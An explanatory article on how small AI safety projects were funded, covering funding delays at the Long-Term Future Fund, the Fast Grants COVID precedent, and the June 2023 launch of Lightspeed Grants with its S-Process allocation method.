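# Lightspeed Grants and fast-turnaround funding rounds for AI safety

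## How small AI safety projects were funded before 2023, and what waiting cost them

Lightspeed Grants was a funding programme that opened in June 2023 to support AI safety (work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm) and other projects that might improve humanity's long-term future. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran it, and the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn supplied most of the money. Applicants could expect a decision within 60 days, or within 14 if they asked for an urgent one.

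Sixty days counted as quick because applicants were used to waiting longer. Only a handful of funders would consider a small AI safety project, and they were often slow for reasons that had little to do with an application's merits.

### The funders

Lightcone is best known for running LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. Its head, Oliver Habryka, had worked as a grantmaker for more than five years at two of the funds described below.

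Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa and co-founded two organisations that work on threats to human survival, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn*. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* puts that year's grants at $51 million. Much of this money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and organises people to assess them, and donors then decide what to pay. Its allocation method, the S-Process, runs on software that Lightcone wrote.

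Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is much bigger. It mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and says it has funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2022 it recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its causes, most of which are unrelated to AI. It also reported using open calls that year to find hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects.

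Someone who wanted $30,000 to spend half a year on a research idea usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Most major funders have minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, as *A qualitative case for LTFF* points out in arguing for supporting the fund. The LTFF began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced the fund's end in 2026.

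Applicants had fewer independent options than there were funders, because the funders shared money and people. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and Habryka was evaluating applications for the LTFF while preparing Lightspeed.

### Getting to a yes, and then getting the money

A funder can take applications in rounds, where evaluators judge them all together after a closing date, or on a rolling basis, where people apply at any time and evaluators judge each application as it arrives. Rounds let evaluators compare candidates side by side and plan for one busy period, but anyone who just misses a closing date has to wait for the next. The LTFF ran three rounds a year until 2021, with around 50 applications in each, so just missing a deadline could add four months before anyone read the application. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the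 rounds with rolling applications. Bergal thought this was a big improvement because it brought in good projects that other funders never had the chance to support.

The wait has two parts. Decision time runs from the application, or the round's closing date, to a yes or no. Payment time, which funders advertise less, runs from the yes to the money reaching the recipient's account. Tallinn's 2024 overview mentions grants from that year that were "slow to disburse" and still unpaid when the year's total was added up. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, lists $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid. Grants that the fund referred elsewhere may account for some of the difference, but the report also includes a $220,000 stipend for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner that the fund had approved and not yet paid.

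One reason for the second wait is that many small projects are not charities, and charitable funders can give to a registered charity far more easily than to a person or an informal group. These projects usually use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the grant and passes it on, often for a fee. This adds another agreement to sign and another transfer to wait for. SFF's grant table, for example, lists Ashgro as the "receiving charity" for AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers. Lightspeed offered successful applicants the services of Hack Club Bank.

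Suppose a researcher lives on a grant of $5,000 a month that runs from January to the end of June. By 1 May the researcher has some results and applies for another six months. If the funder answers in 29 days and pays four weeks later, the money arrives on 27 June, before the first grant ends. If the answer takes 54 days, the researcher goes about three weeks without pay. If it takes 120 days, the money arrives on 26 September, and the researcher has gone almost three months without pay, which would have come to more than $14,000, even though the funder approved the project.

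Many people in that position would take a job in July, leaving nobody to do the work. Applying earlier is of limited help, because to allow for a 120-day decision and a four-week payment, the researcher would have to apply by 2 February, a month into the first grant, with almost nothing to report.

Habryka (2023) gave much the same diagnosis when announcing the new programme in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, complaining that existing grantmakers could take months to respond, often without updates, and that this made small experiments disproportionately burdensome. Applicants who need a little money for a trial, and more if it goes well, have to wait through the uncertainty twice. Habryka was promoting an alternative, but had also seen the problem as a grantmaker. The first readers to comment already agreed. One wrote that organisations in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to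 which most of these funders had ties, did not seem to keep their promises about response times and seemed willing to accept the harm to applicants' mental health.

### How slow the Long-Term Future Fund was

The LTFF published enough figures to check such complaints. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant hardly changed, staying between $35,000 and $38,000, so nearly all the growth was in the number of decisions the fund had to make. Bergal and colleagues report that applications rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023.

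The people making those decisions mostly had other jobs. Fund managers typically gave the LTFF between three and ten hours a week, and EA Funds, which housed it, had one full-time employee. In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, five of them temporary guests. If all nine kept to those hours, together they had between 1.3 and 4.3 hours per application to read it, call references, argue about it and write it up.

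Rolling applications had brought in the good projects, but they also made the strain worse. Managers who had once cleared their calendars for three busy periods a year now had to track dozens of deadlines year-round. Turnover was also high, and Bergal, who assigned the applications and gave many of them a second reading, became a bottleneck.

The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, which is respectable for a fund staffed like this. The mean was 54 days, so some applicants must have waited much longer than the typical one. Since the faster half of responses took at most 29 days, the slower half must have averaged at least 79. The same mean would also fit a fund that answered 95 out of 100 applicants in 30 days on average and left the other five waiting for nearly 17 months.

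Both calculations are estimates, not measurements. The fund computed its mean over its entire history but its median over only sixteen months, and Bergal warned that the mean was very unstable. Bergal described very long delays on a small number of applications, which is closer to the second pattern than the first.

Even the median may understate how long applicants waited. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, but 50.0% excluding desk rejections (refusals without a full evaluation), which implies that it desk-rejected about a quarter of applications. If the median includes those quick refusals, applicants who got a full evaluation typically waited longer than 29 days. The average would also leave out any application that never got an answer, since it has no response time.

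For the researcher in the example, the longest waits matter more than the median. Applicants can't tell in advance whose decisions will be slow, so a careful applicant has to plan for a long wait. By mid-2023 the LTFF warned on its application form that it was short of capacity and might miss an applicant's stated deadline, and it encouraged people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too.

### Donors who wait for each other

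Overworked evaluators explain only part of the delay. A funder may also hold back on purpose, in the hope that somebody else will pay.

The charity evaluator GiveWell set out the logic in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). In its example, Alice and Bob both like a charity that needs a certain sum, and either would give all of it. If Alice learns that Bob intends to give, she does best to keep her money for something else, since the charity will get what it needs anyway. The same is true for Bob, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell preferred that both be honest and pay half.

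GiveWell had just faced a real case, in which a donor revealed a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could make good use of $6.3 million in total, while the donor would have liked it to receive as much as $8.3 million. If GiveWell took the donor's plan into account, it would steer $1 million less to SCI from everyone else, and SCI would end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing until the end of the giving season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million, so the donor's openness was about to cost it $1 million. GiveWell split the difference and set the target at $6.8 million.

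The outcome can be worse when two donors share a first choice but disagree about the second. Each may give to their own second choice immediately and count on the other to fund the first. As the EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* points out, the charity they both like best then gets nothing.

Some donors do behave this way. *Solving donation coordination problems* describes a poll of prospective donors to Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. About half the respondents said they were waiting until the end of its fundraiser to give, at least partly because their gift might otherwise make no difference. The delay used up perhaps a month of the organisation's staff time. The poll was held in a comment thread, so it is weak evidence about donors in general, but the respondents were at least reporting their own reasons.

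Habryka called the same behaviour among AI safety funders "donor-chicken". It is hard to say how often it delayed small projects, because the evidence is mainly testimony from people who worked in or near the funds. It probably did less harm to individuals than to organisations with several staff. A funder gains little by waiting to save $35,000, and most of the larger funders would not have considered so small a request anyway. An organisation that needs $500,000 and applies to SFF, the LTFF and Open Philanthropy at the same time is much more exposed, because each has a good reason to ask what the other two are doing. While they find out, the organisation cannot safely hire anyone or sign a lease.

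### When the money shrank

The FTX Future Fund, backed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022. It planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's team resigned. In their resignation letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said there were "many committed grants" that the fund would be unable to honour.

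Stranded applicants turned to the remaining funders, which raised their funding bar, the minimum quality a project needs to get a grant. Open Philanthropy first took time to work out where its bar should be. Its November notice, *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, announced a pause on most new commitments in AI safety and related fields. Calls for applications stayed open, but staff would delay evaluating most applications. They might make exceptions for urgent requests that looked very strong, especially small ones.

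Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw this side of Open Philanthropy's work, explained the new bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by comparing pairs and asking which grant they would make if they could make only one. They divided the ranking into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with a yearly budget that would spend the available capital over 20 to 50 years. The new rule was to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under certain conditions, including that the grant did not take too long to investigate. Measured in dollars, about 40% of the earlier grantmaking would have passed the stricter test and about 70% the looser one. The pause had ended about a month before Karnofsky announced it, so for some weeks applicants had no public sign that funding had resumed.

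The LTFF also raised its bar at the end of 2022. By its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. A slow answer had therefore become riskier as well as more expensive, because an unchanged project that met the bar in September might miss it in January.

By July 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month and had $992,870 in reserve. Until it could raise more money, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared even the new bar. Some applicants did not know about the hold. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote publicly that they had sent two emails over four months and received neither a decision nor a reply. The fund apologised for missing the emails and explained where the application stood.

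## Fast Grants for COVID research, 2020 to 2021

Fast Grants opened in April 2020, three years before Lightspeed, to fund research on COVID-19. It offered scientists at academic institutions between $10,000 and $500,000 and promised the first applicants an answer within 48 hours. Its founders were Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia; Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe; and Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley. By January 2022 they had given more than $50 million to over 260 projects.

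Some later AI safety schemes borrowed the programme's name. Most of the detail about how Fast Grants worked comes from its founders, who described it in the June 2021 a16z essay *What we learned doing fast grants*.

### Ten days to launch

Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, traces the programme to a conversation between Collison and Cowen in March 2020. Both already worried that scientific progress was slowing down. The first lockdowns had begun, and leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to the new virus. According to figures the founders cite, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, usually takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. They had expected the government to switch to a wartime pace. Their model was the National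 Defense Research Committee of the Second World War, which could review a project within a week and authorise it the next day.

They were able to launch on 7 April, about ten days after having the idea, partly because they didn't have to build an organisation. Cowen chaired the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason, which already ran Emergent Ventures, a programme of quick grants outside medicine. Fast Grants became part of Emergent Ventures and used its systems, and Mercatus kept less than 3% of the money for overheads.

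The donors included Elon Musk, Jack Dorsey, Reid Hoffman, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Schmidt Futures. Several individuals gave seven-figure sums without speaking to the founders. Few organisations contributed, which the founders attributed to the project seeming "a bit weird". The Thistledown Foundation, which Shopify's Tobias Lütke and Fiona McKean set up, was one of them and committed $5 million for successful Canadian applicants.

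Most of this money went into a common pool, so donors were funding a process rather than particular projects. This left little room for what Habryka called "donor-chicken", in which donors wait for one another to fund a project.

### How an application became a payment

The application form took less than 30 minutes to fill in. Applicants had to be principal investigators (scientists who run their own lab or research programme) at an academic institution in any country. According to the programme's page, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, they also had to be already working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months, and to need more money to finish it. The founders expected these rules to limit applications to a few hundred, but within a week they had received 4,000 serious ones and almost no spam.

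Twenty reviewers scored the applications, using software the team had written for the job. Most of the reviewers were early in their careers and worked at leading universities and labs. At least three reviewers read every funded application, but they didn't have to agree, since the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. By contrast, a successful NIH application is typically reviewed by 10 to 20 scientists and officials over three phases.

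The founders estimate that each reviewer spent 20 to 40 hours reviewing applications. The programme eventually received more than 6,000, which leaves between four and eight minutes of reviewer time for each, or between six and twelve if the estimate covers only the first 4,000. By comparison, the LTFF's managers had more than an hour per application, even though they were overstretched.

The reviewers sent their recommendations to Emergent Ventures, which made the grants. The money went to the scientist or the university, as the applicant preferred, as quickly as the university could accept it. This was usually within a week, according to *Fast Grants*, a description of the programme by the Audacious Project, which helped fund it. Universities normally keep part of a grant to cover buildings and administration, and Fast Grants limited that share to 10%.

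Recipients had few obligations afterwards. They had to post their papers as preprints when they submitted them to a journal, and send a monthly update for six months, which could be a single paragraph. They could change how they spent the money as long as it still went on COVID research. Apart from the reviewers, four part-time staff ran the programme, each spending a few hours a week on it after the initial set-up.

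### The 48-hour promise

The founders report that they gave out the first round of grants within 48 hours, and according to the programme's page, more than 130 grants met that timetable. One grant whose exact dates are known took longer. Jonathon Maguire, a paediatrics professor at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April for money to study COVID in children and their families. He was approved on 16 April and paid on 20 April, according to Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. Pulse Nigeria reported at the launch that the 48-hour period would start on 12 April, but even counting from then, the decision took four days. Two weeks from application to payment is still remarkably fast for medical research.

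Other applicants may have had to wait for donations to come in. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and nonprofits, reports that Fast Grants spent its initial funding on 68 projects within two weeks. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that the first call eventually funded 127 projects for about $21 million. If both figures are right, almost half of those grants depended on money that arrived later. But InfluenceWatch gets the date of the second call wrong, so its figure of 68 may also be unreliable.

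The programme also stopped taking applications while the founders looked for more money, and reopened on 12 July. A scientist who had a good idea in early June had to wait more than a month to apply, a delay that decision times don't include.

For the second call, the founders promised an answer within 14 days instead of two. By July many of the obvious projects were under way, and reviewers often had to look at earlier results before judging a new proposal. The programme had made 176 awards by 15 August. Based on its final totals, a little over 4% of applications succeeded and the average grant was around $190,000, about five times the LTFF's average.

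### What recipients said about their own grants

The founders later surveyed the recipients. Of those who answered, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", which was roughly what the founders had hoped for. Another 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it.

The second figure is the one people quote, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because the founders gave neither the number of people who answered nor the response rate. If half of 260 recipients replied, about 83 of them gave the stronger answer, and the share among all recipients could be anywhere from 32% to 82%, depending on how the other half would have answered.

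Even with a perfect response rate, the larger problem would have remained that recipients were guessing what would have happened without the grant. They were also reporting to their funders, who might fund them again. A scientist with no other offer in April 2020 could sincerely believe that the project would have died, but most people stop looking for money once they have it. The founders partly concede this, writing that most recipients might have found the money eventually. Their best judgment is that the programme brought forward "some quite important work" by perhaps six months.

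The founders could have checked the 64% figure against the more than 5,000 applicants they turned down. They had tracked everyone's scores, so they could have picked out the applicants who narrowly missed funding and asked what became of their projects. The figure would be believable if most of those projects had been abandoned, but would look much too high if most had gone ahead by the end of 2020 with someone else's money. Nothing suggests that the founders made this comparison.

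Other answers in the survey are more reliable because they describe the respondents' working lives and involve less guesswork. About 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. Still, people who applied to an experimental funder may have been more frustrated with the usual ones than their colleagues were. The 78% figure also supports putting fewer restrictions on grants, which a funder could do without making decisions any faster.

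None of this shows whether the research was useful. The founders found about 356 papers that credit Fast Grants, including several widely cited ones, though a credit shows only that a grant helped support the work. They acknowledge that the programme did not change the timeline for vaccines, which mattered more than anything else in the pandemic response.

In 2021 they planned to look more closely at the projects, but no independent evaluation of the grants seems to have followed. Brian Nosek runs the Center for Open Science, which had received a Fast Grant, and he welcomes new ways of funding research. But he complained to Stiffman that people try to improve science with good ideas and intentions "but without good evidence" of whether the changes work.

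### Saliva tests and stalled drug trials

The founders' leading example of success is SalivaDirect, a COVID test developed at Yale. Early in the pandemic, testing usually meant having a trained clinician push a swab deep into the patient's nose, and both swabs and clinicians were in short supply. The Yale team showed that a test using saliva, which people can collect themselves, could work just as well. A paper on the Fast Grants page, whose authors include two of the programme's Yale grantees, compared saliva and swab samples from the same patients. Saliva detected the virus more often and more consistently.

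A few months make a real difference to a project like this, because the shortage was worst early on. The team had failed to get timely funding from Yale's School of Public Health, even though the university has an endowment of more than $30 billion. It is unknown how long the team would have waited without Fast Grants.

The largest grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada, who co-leads the TOGETHER trial, which tests several COVID treatments at once. In October 2021 the team published results showing that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%. Mills told Borthwick that a traditional funder would not have paid for the trial, and that getting the money quickly helped the team start recruiting patients in Brazil.

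The founders also write that "lots of our grants do not appear to have led to useful discoveries", which they take as a possible sign that they were willing to take risks. They don't name these grants, and the public list of recipients gives each grant's purpose but not its result. The list includes two studies of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that larger trials found did not help COVID patients. One of the two studies was meant to test whether the drug protected health workers from infection. That was a reasonable question in April 2020, and a clear negative result would have been useful.

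The clearest disappointment was a group of American trials of existing drugs, very few of which took place after Fast Grants funded them. The founders mostly blame the universities' review boards, which have to approve research on human subjects, and similar internal bodies, which stayed slow even in the pandemic. One exception was Bert Vogelstein's team at Johns Hopkins, which began testing a blood pressure drug within two months of getting its grant.

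Faster funding helps only when a project is waiting for money. A trial needs both money and approval before it can start, and a researcher can apply for both at the same time. If approval takes six months, the trial will start at the same time whether the funder answers in two days or five months.

### The critics

In October 2020, while the programme was still running, the Washington Post reported that several researchers, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies. Critics also feared that it would favour people with prominent backgrounds and overlook young scientists, according to InfluenceWatch's summary of the coverage.

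The founders' own experience supports the critics' second point. A large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions, even though the scoring gave no formal weight to where an applicant worked. The founders had assumed that scientists at top universities would soon have plenty of money, leaving Fast Grants to find good work elsewhere. A reviewer with only a few minutes has little to go on except the applicant's record. Mills praised the programme to Borthwick for picking people with a history of being highly productive.

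The founders reply that many of these scientists had little or no other funding when they applied. That is a good answer to the objection that the money was wasted on people who didn't need it, but it does little to address the unfairness to equally able scientists at less famous universities. The founders describe an "unapologetic effort" to find promising projects quickly, without trying to optimise for "perfection or fairness".

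They also doubt that a longer review would have changed many of their decisions. They could have tested this cheaply by giving a second panel a month to read a few hundred of the same applications. If that panel had picked mostly the same projects, the case for quick review would be much stronger.

Outsiders also cannot easily check for favouritism. The Audacious Project describes the reviewers as anonymous, and recipients could choose not to appear on the public list. The list includes Hsu, one of the three founders, who received a grant to find biological markers of COVID. It does not show who approved the grant or whether Hsu stood aside. Hsu's project may well have deserved the money, and some overlap between funders and applicants is hard to avoid in a small field.

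Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic but object to making it the normal way to fund science. They expect that doing so would seriously harm transparency and equity, and they think the promised gains in creativity and efficiency are unlikely. The founders of Fast Grants partly agree. They write that 48 hours would not be the best turnaround in every situation, and they ask for a greater variety of funders. However, they also think a simpler process could lead to better research in ordinary times, and their evidence for that is much weaker than their evidence that quick decisions are possible.

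The economist John Cochrane liked the programme but wondered why public agencies had not already done the same. Cochrane (2021), in *Fast grants and the economics of subsidizing science*, suggests that some of the delay has a purpose, because anyone giving away money, especially taxpayers' money, has to guard against fraud, nepotism and favouritism. A private donor who is willing to look foolish can skip some of those checks. Cochrane also noted that Fast Grants relied on reputations it had not created. Its applicants already ran labs because universities and slower funders had spent years assessing researchers.

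Some of the observers in Stiffman's article doubted that small experiments like this were worth the money, since the government was already backing similar approaches. The record of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a smaller federal agency than the NIH, partly supports them. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) reports that the NSF made over 800 pandemic-related grants in 2020, worth $140 million, or about $175,000 each, which is close to the Fast Grants average. Almost all of them came from two existing schemes that usually get money to researchers in less than a month. Fast Grants was therefore not the only quick source of money that spring, but it was much the fastest, and it could give up to $500,000, while the NSF schemes stopped at $200,000 or $300,000.

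### What made the speed possible

The crisis made it easier for funders to pick out good applications quickly, in ways that normal conditions would not. This weakens the hopeful conclusion of a World Economic Forum article (2020) that if funders could do so within hours or weeks during a crisis, they could do the same under normal conditions.

The pandemic gave busy people a reason to set aside other work. According to Inside Philanthropy, Cowen advised other funders to put "your top people" on it full time. The NIH's quickest pandemic programme, which paid companies to produce more tests, took an average of 35 days to fund successful applications. It relied on industry professionals who spent 40 hours a week reviewing applications for little or no pay, and IFP doubts that the agency could count on this in normal times.

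The emergency also made the choices simpler. Reviewers were looking for cheap projects that would help against one disease within six months, and the founders say they "picked the most obvious bets". When the obvious bets ran out after about three months, their decision time rose from two days to fourteen. Mistakes also mattered less. IFP argues that a funder's success in a crisis depends on its biggest wins, so a few poor grants are acceptable for the sake of speed.

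Nearly all Fast Grants applicants ran a research group at a university, which had already checked their qualifications and had an office for receiving grants. Fast Grants could therefore review an application in a few minutes and pay quickly. Small AI safety projects often had no such institution behind them, so a funder had more to check and might need a fiscal sponsor before it could pay.

The last advantage was that donors had already provided the money, so approving a grant did not mean having to find a new funder. When money ran low, the founders stopped taking applications until they had raised more. The LTFF, by contrast, kept taking applications during its own shortage in 2023.

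## The June 2023 launch and how decisions were to be made

Habryka announced Lightspeed Grants on 7 June 2023. Lightspeed had few of Fast Grants' advantages. To move quickly, it planned a grant round in which about five evaluators would divide the money together and answer all applicants around the start of August. Applicants who couldn't wait that long could use a faster track, in which one person could approve a grant alone.

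### What Lightspeed offered

The first round had a budget of $5 million, and Habryka expected future rounds would probably have more. Applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to the full $5 million, and had until the end of 6 July to apply.

Lightspeed Grants promised decisions in 30 to 60 days, or in 14 days for applicants who asked for an urgent answer. The wait varied because the plan was to answer everyone at about the same time. Someone who applied on the first day would wait about 60 days, until early August, while someone who applied on the last day would wait about 30. Habryka told a reader that the 14 days also ran from submission, so an urgent applicant on 7 June could expect to hear by 21 June, while the round was still open. The announcement included no promise about payment time.

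*Launching Lightspeed Grants* lists four areas of interest: reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, preventing the creation or spread of new pathogens, improving the reasoning of important decision-makers, and finding considerations that could change how people think about the future. Applicants could also propose projects in other fields, and Habryka expected to fund several of them.

To show what a good application looked like, Habryka listed seven grants that the LTFF and SFF had already made. The smallest was $13,000 for RADVAC, a group of scientists developing COVID vaccines that people could give themselves. The largest was $524,000 for FAR, an organisation that does technical AI safety research. The others included $23,544 for twelve episodes of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP and $82,000 for a year of Robert Miles's videos about AI safety. The seven grants averaged about $176,000, nearly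 five times the LTFF's usual grant. At that average, $5 million would have paid for about 28 grants.

### A better deal for applicants and donors

One of Habryka's two aims was to make applying less painful. He wanted most applicants eventually to hear back within two weeks, and to have to do little more than explain why their project was a good idea and why they were the right people for it. The 60-day promise was a more cautious target for the first round.

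The other aim was to bring in new donors. As Habryka saw it, a donor to this field could fund friends and acquaintances, start a foundation, or give to something like the LTFF and have little say in how the money was spent. The LTFF had also been publishing fewer explanations of its grants, so donors could not easily see what they were paying for. Lightspeed would let them read applications, follow evaluators they trusted or bring their own, and give to projects directly.

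The timing looked good, because public interest in the dangers of AI had risen sharply that spring. One reader guessed that a central fundraising effort could bring in at least $10 million. Habryka asked for introductions to potential donors, and expected more good applications than Lightspeed could fund. Donors who emailed would get a reply within 24 hours.

These aims conflict, because donors who want to read applications and compare evaluators need time, and applicants have to wait for them. Fast Grants had avoided this problem with its common pool. Lightspeed let its funders change how much they gave, or withdraw, after seeing the evaluations. That made joining less risky for new donors, but it left the size of the budget uncertain until the end of the round.

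### A form for one or two hours

Habryka wanted people to spend only one or two hours on the application. Lightspeed held a two-hour video call every Thursday until the deadline so that people who tended to worry or procrastinate could fill in the form and ask questions. Applicants could also edit their answers after submitting them.

Austin Chen's *Manifund Regranting Program*, an application that is still public, shows roughly what the form required. Chen, a co-founder of the forecasting site Manifold Markets, asked for $500,000 for Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to make grants with. The form asked for a reference, a one-sentence description, a summary, the project's goals, the applicant's track record, and the amount requested with a rough breakdown. Chen answered in a few hundred words. His three-line budget allocated about 60% to new grantmakers, 30% to topping up the budgets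 of good ones, and 10% to running costs.

The form also asked whether Chen needed a response "faster than mid-August", which was already a little later than the date in the announcement.

A short form can still lead people to exaggerate. *grant applications and grand narratives* recounts its author's application to Lightspeed for a literature review on stimulants. While answering the questions, the author began to describe a much bigger project, including a protocol for people to test on themselves which medication worked best. The author did not want to develop the protocol and removed it before submitting. The essay mainly blames the questions about how a project might expand.

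Lightspeed probably asked applicants about more than one budget because its evaluators had to judge what each project would do with different amounts of money. But applicants had a reason to make the larger budgets sound exciting, whether or not they wanted to run a larger project.

### Doubts on launch day

Most of the first comments were friendly, but some readers suggested changing the name. One who liked the project thought "lightspeed" should mean about 24 hours and proposed "Quite Fast Grants". Another suggested "Lightweight Grants", which would have described the application form accurately.

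The reader who had complained about broken promises on response times asked why Lightspeed would be any different. Habryka thought the criticism was fair, but expected to meet the August date because the whole evaluation process was built around it. Habryka also expected to answer urgent applicants within 14 days, but was much less sure what the answers would be, and warned that Lightspeed might "just end up rejecting a lot of people".

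This qualification mattered because a funder can meet any deadline by rejecting applications. A quick rejection is still useful to someone who can then apply elsewhere or take a job, but it is not what most people would expect from a programme called Lightspeed. Judging the 14-day promise properly requires knowing how many urgent applicants got money as well as how many got an answer.

The same reader doubted that anyone could work out the tax treatment of a grant in an hour or two. Habryka agreed that this could take longer and told people to apply anyway.

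### How the evaluators would share out the money

Lightspeed and its funders would choose the evaluators together, looking for good general reasoning and networks that included the applicants or their references. An evaluator who already knows someone can do much less checking, which saves time but favours well-connected applicants. Fast Grants had a similar weakness in that it favoured applicants from top universities.

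The evaluators would use SFF's S-Process. Each evaluator draws a curve for every project showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually slopes downwards. The first $20,000 might allow a researcher to work on a project at all, while the next $20,000 might pay for an assistant who is helpful but not essential. The software can compare the curves to work out the order in which the evaluator would hand out money, including when to switch from one project to another.

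The funders read the evaluators' reasoning and decide how much money each evaluator should distribute. They can give larger budgets to evaluators whose judgment they trust more.

The difficulty is that evaluators often like the same projects. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) gives a simple example. One donor has $900 and likes charities A, B and C, and another has $100 and likes C and D. If each splits the money evenly, C gets $350 and D gets $50. If the smaller donor had known that C would already receive $300, they would probably have given more to D.

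Lightspeed's software was meant to correct for this with refunds. It first works out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part. When several evaluators fund the same part of a project's budget, they split the cost and get the rest of their money back. For example, if four evaluators each fund the same $1,000 of a project's budget, the project gets $1,000, and each evaluator pays $250 and gets $750 back. They then spend their refunds on whatever they would have funded next, again ignoring the others' choices. The software repeats these steps until little or nothing is left to refund.

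In an invented example, two evaluators, Mira and Tom, each have $100,000 to divide among a podcast, a workshop and a software tool. Both would first give $60,000 to the podcast, which they agree needs no more than that. Mira would then give $40,000 to the workshop and $20,000 to the tool, and put anything left over into the workshop. Tom sees no point in the workshop and would give everything after the podcast to the tool.

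| Pass | What Mira supports | What Tom supports | New refund to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Podcast $60,000; workshop $40,000 | Podcast $60,000; tool $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | Podcast $60,000; workshop $50,000; tool $20,000 | Podcast $60,000; tool $70,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Podcast $60,000; workshop $60,000; tool $20,000 | Podcast $60,000; tool $80,000 | $0 |

On the first pass, both have paid for the whole $60,000 podcast, so each gets $30,000 back. Mira spends hers on the tool and the workshop, and Tom spends his on the tool. They now overlap on the first $20,000 of the tool, so each gets another $10,000 back. Mira puts hers into the workshop and Tom puts his into the tool. This creates no new overlap, so the process ends with $60,000 for the podcast, $60,000 for the workshop and $80,000 for the tool.

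Without the refunds, the podcast would have received $120,000, twice what either evaluator thought it could use, and the other two projects would have received $40,000 each. If Mira and Tom had each left the podcast for the other to fund, it would have received nothing. Habryka wanted the process to prevent both accidents.

### What the method favours

The workshop gets $60,000 even though Tom thinks it is worthless. SFF says the S-Process deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, generally ranking them above projects that all of them find acceptable. Fast Grants took the same view, which makes sense for anyone looking for unusual ideas that most experts might dismiss.

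It makes less sense if Tom thinks the workshop would do harm. He can try to persuade Mira or the funders, but the method in Lightspeed's announcement gives him no way to take money away from a project Mira supports. In SFF's own round that year, evaluators who objected to a grant could have it marked with an asterisk in the public list, but none did.

The funders' choice of budgets matters most where the evaluators disagree. If the funders trusted Mira more and gave her $150,000 and Tom $50,000, the podcast would still get $60,000, but the workshop would get $110,000 and the tool only $30,000.

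In this version, Tom pays half of the podcast's cost from a budget only a third the size of Mira's. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the announcement of a later funding platform, describes a rule under which evaluators split shared costs in proportion to their budgets. Tom would then pay $15,000 towards the podcast instead of $30,000, and the tool would end up with $50,000. This could matter to a new donor who brings an evaluator with a small budget into a round funded mostly by Tallinn.

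The refunds also don't remove the incentive to hide one's preferences. Suppose, with equal budgets again, that Mira pretends not to care about the podcast. Tom then pays for all of it, and Mira has more to spend elsewhere. The podcast still gets $60,000, but the workshop's funding rises from $60,000 to $90,000, and the tool's falls from $80,000 to $50,000. Mira prefers this result, but if Tom also pretends not to care about the podcast, it gets nothing, and they are back to donor-chicken.

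The method works well if evaluators are honest about what they value. They have some reason to be, because they are spending other people's money and the funders can read their explanations. Habryka described the assumptions behind the method as "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

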